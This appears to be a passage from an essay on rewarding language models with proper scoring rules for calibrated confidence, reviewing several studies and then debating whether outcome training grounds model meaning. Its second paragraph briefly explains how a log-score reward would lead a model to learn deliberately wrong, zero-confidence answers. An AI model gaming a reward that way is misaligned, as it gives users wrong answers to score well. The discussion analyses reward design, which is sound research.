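Developers can also use a proper scoring rule as a reward, so that a model's stated confidence affects its training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B to reason, answer a question and state a confidence $q$. Its reward was

$$c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

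Not every proper scoring rule works here. Suppose the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the reward used the logarithm of the stated probability instead, giving that answer with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would learn to give such answers. With the Brier score, the best answer with 50% confidence earns 0.25 on average, and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

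The researchers trained the model on 20,000 questions with short background texts, from which they had sometimes removed the facts needed to answer. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six unfamiliar question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
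| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On unfamiliar tasks, training improved the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, as well as lowering its confidence overall. Its AUROC rose from 0.54 in the base model to 0.68. But its average error was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Most of the benefit came from the reward. When the researchers told the trained model not to reason about its uncertainty, its error on the trained task rose only from 0.03 to 0.09.

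Others have had less success with this method. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a similar reward left the average confidence of a larger Qwen model between 0.91 and 0.93 after 437 training steps, though the researchers did little to tune the training. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward were still overconfident overall and lost their advantage in calibration on unfamiliar tasks. Such rewards can clearly improve calibration on the trained task, but it is uncertain how far the improvement carries over to other tasks.

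The reward also depends on an answer key that people wrote. If the key listed "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" as true, the model would get the highest reward by agreeing with full confidence. Training on the outcomes of real events avoids this problem. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 news questions, such as whether the US government would suspend certain tariffs by a given date. The model received only information from before a cut-off date, and its reward depended on what happened afterwards.

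On 965 new questions, training with the Brier score as the reward reduced the average Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165 and the expected calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057. Someone who knew that 28.5% of the events happened and always gave that probability would have scored 0.204. Part of the improvement probably came from learning that most events in such questions don't happen, since the trained models gave low probabilities much more often. The AUROC rose only from 0.725 to 0.751. Some of the researchers work for a company that develops AI forecasting, but the result fits with *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which reports that forecasting training also improved a small model's calibration on other kinds of tasks.

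Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the training to the search for evidence. A forecast may be poor because the forecaster missed evidence or because they drew overconfident probabilities from it. Ye and colleagues rewarded a model for the accuracy of its final probabilities after it had chosen its own searches, so the training could correct both faults. The average Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one test, where dividing the probability equally among the possible outcomes scored 0.771, and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores add up the errors over several outcomes, so they aren't comparable with Turtel and colleagues'. The researchers also swapped the evidence that the trained and untrained models had found, and showed that the trained model both found better evidence and drew better probabilities from it.

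### Is this still learning from text alone?

The argument from form applies to systems that learn only from text. A model that is rewarded when its forecasts come true has another source of information, so its success falls outside the argument's scope and doesn't refute it. A defender could object that the outcome also arrives through text, because in Turtel and colleagues' study a separate system read later news articles to decide what had happened. But the reward is a number rather than a sentence, and as long as the articles were accurate, it depends on whether the government suspended the tariffs.

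Lin points out that post-training changes the same parameters that store what the model learned in pretraining, so a defender of the parrot view can't treat outcome training as a separate addition to a text-only model. On Mollo and Millière's theory, outcome training is the clearest way for a model's states to acquire the function of tracking events, because it strengthens whatever led to accurate forecasts. The parrot view could still be right that the model doesn't intend to tell anyone anything, since outcome training doesn't show that it does.

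Tools and images help less than they seem to. A model that looks up tonight's weather forecast may just repeat the forecaster's probability. Images can connect the word "rain" to what rain looks like, but a photograph can't show a 70% chance of rain. Forecasts of 70% are good if it rains after about 70% of them, and a model can learn how often it does only from outcomes or from text that records them accurately. Mollo and Millière similarly argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding.

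The argument's premise still holds for base models, and there is little evidence about what their probabilities track when most writers are wrong. Chatbots fall somewhere in between. Damani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nearly all successful training of reasoning models rewarded right answers without scoring confidence. A chatbot trained this way has learned from more than text, because its training also depended on which of its answers were right. But it may never have been trained to make its use of the word "likely" match actual outcomes, such as the weather in Manchester.
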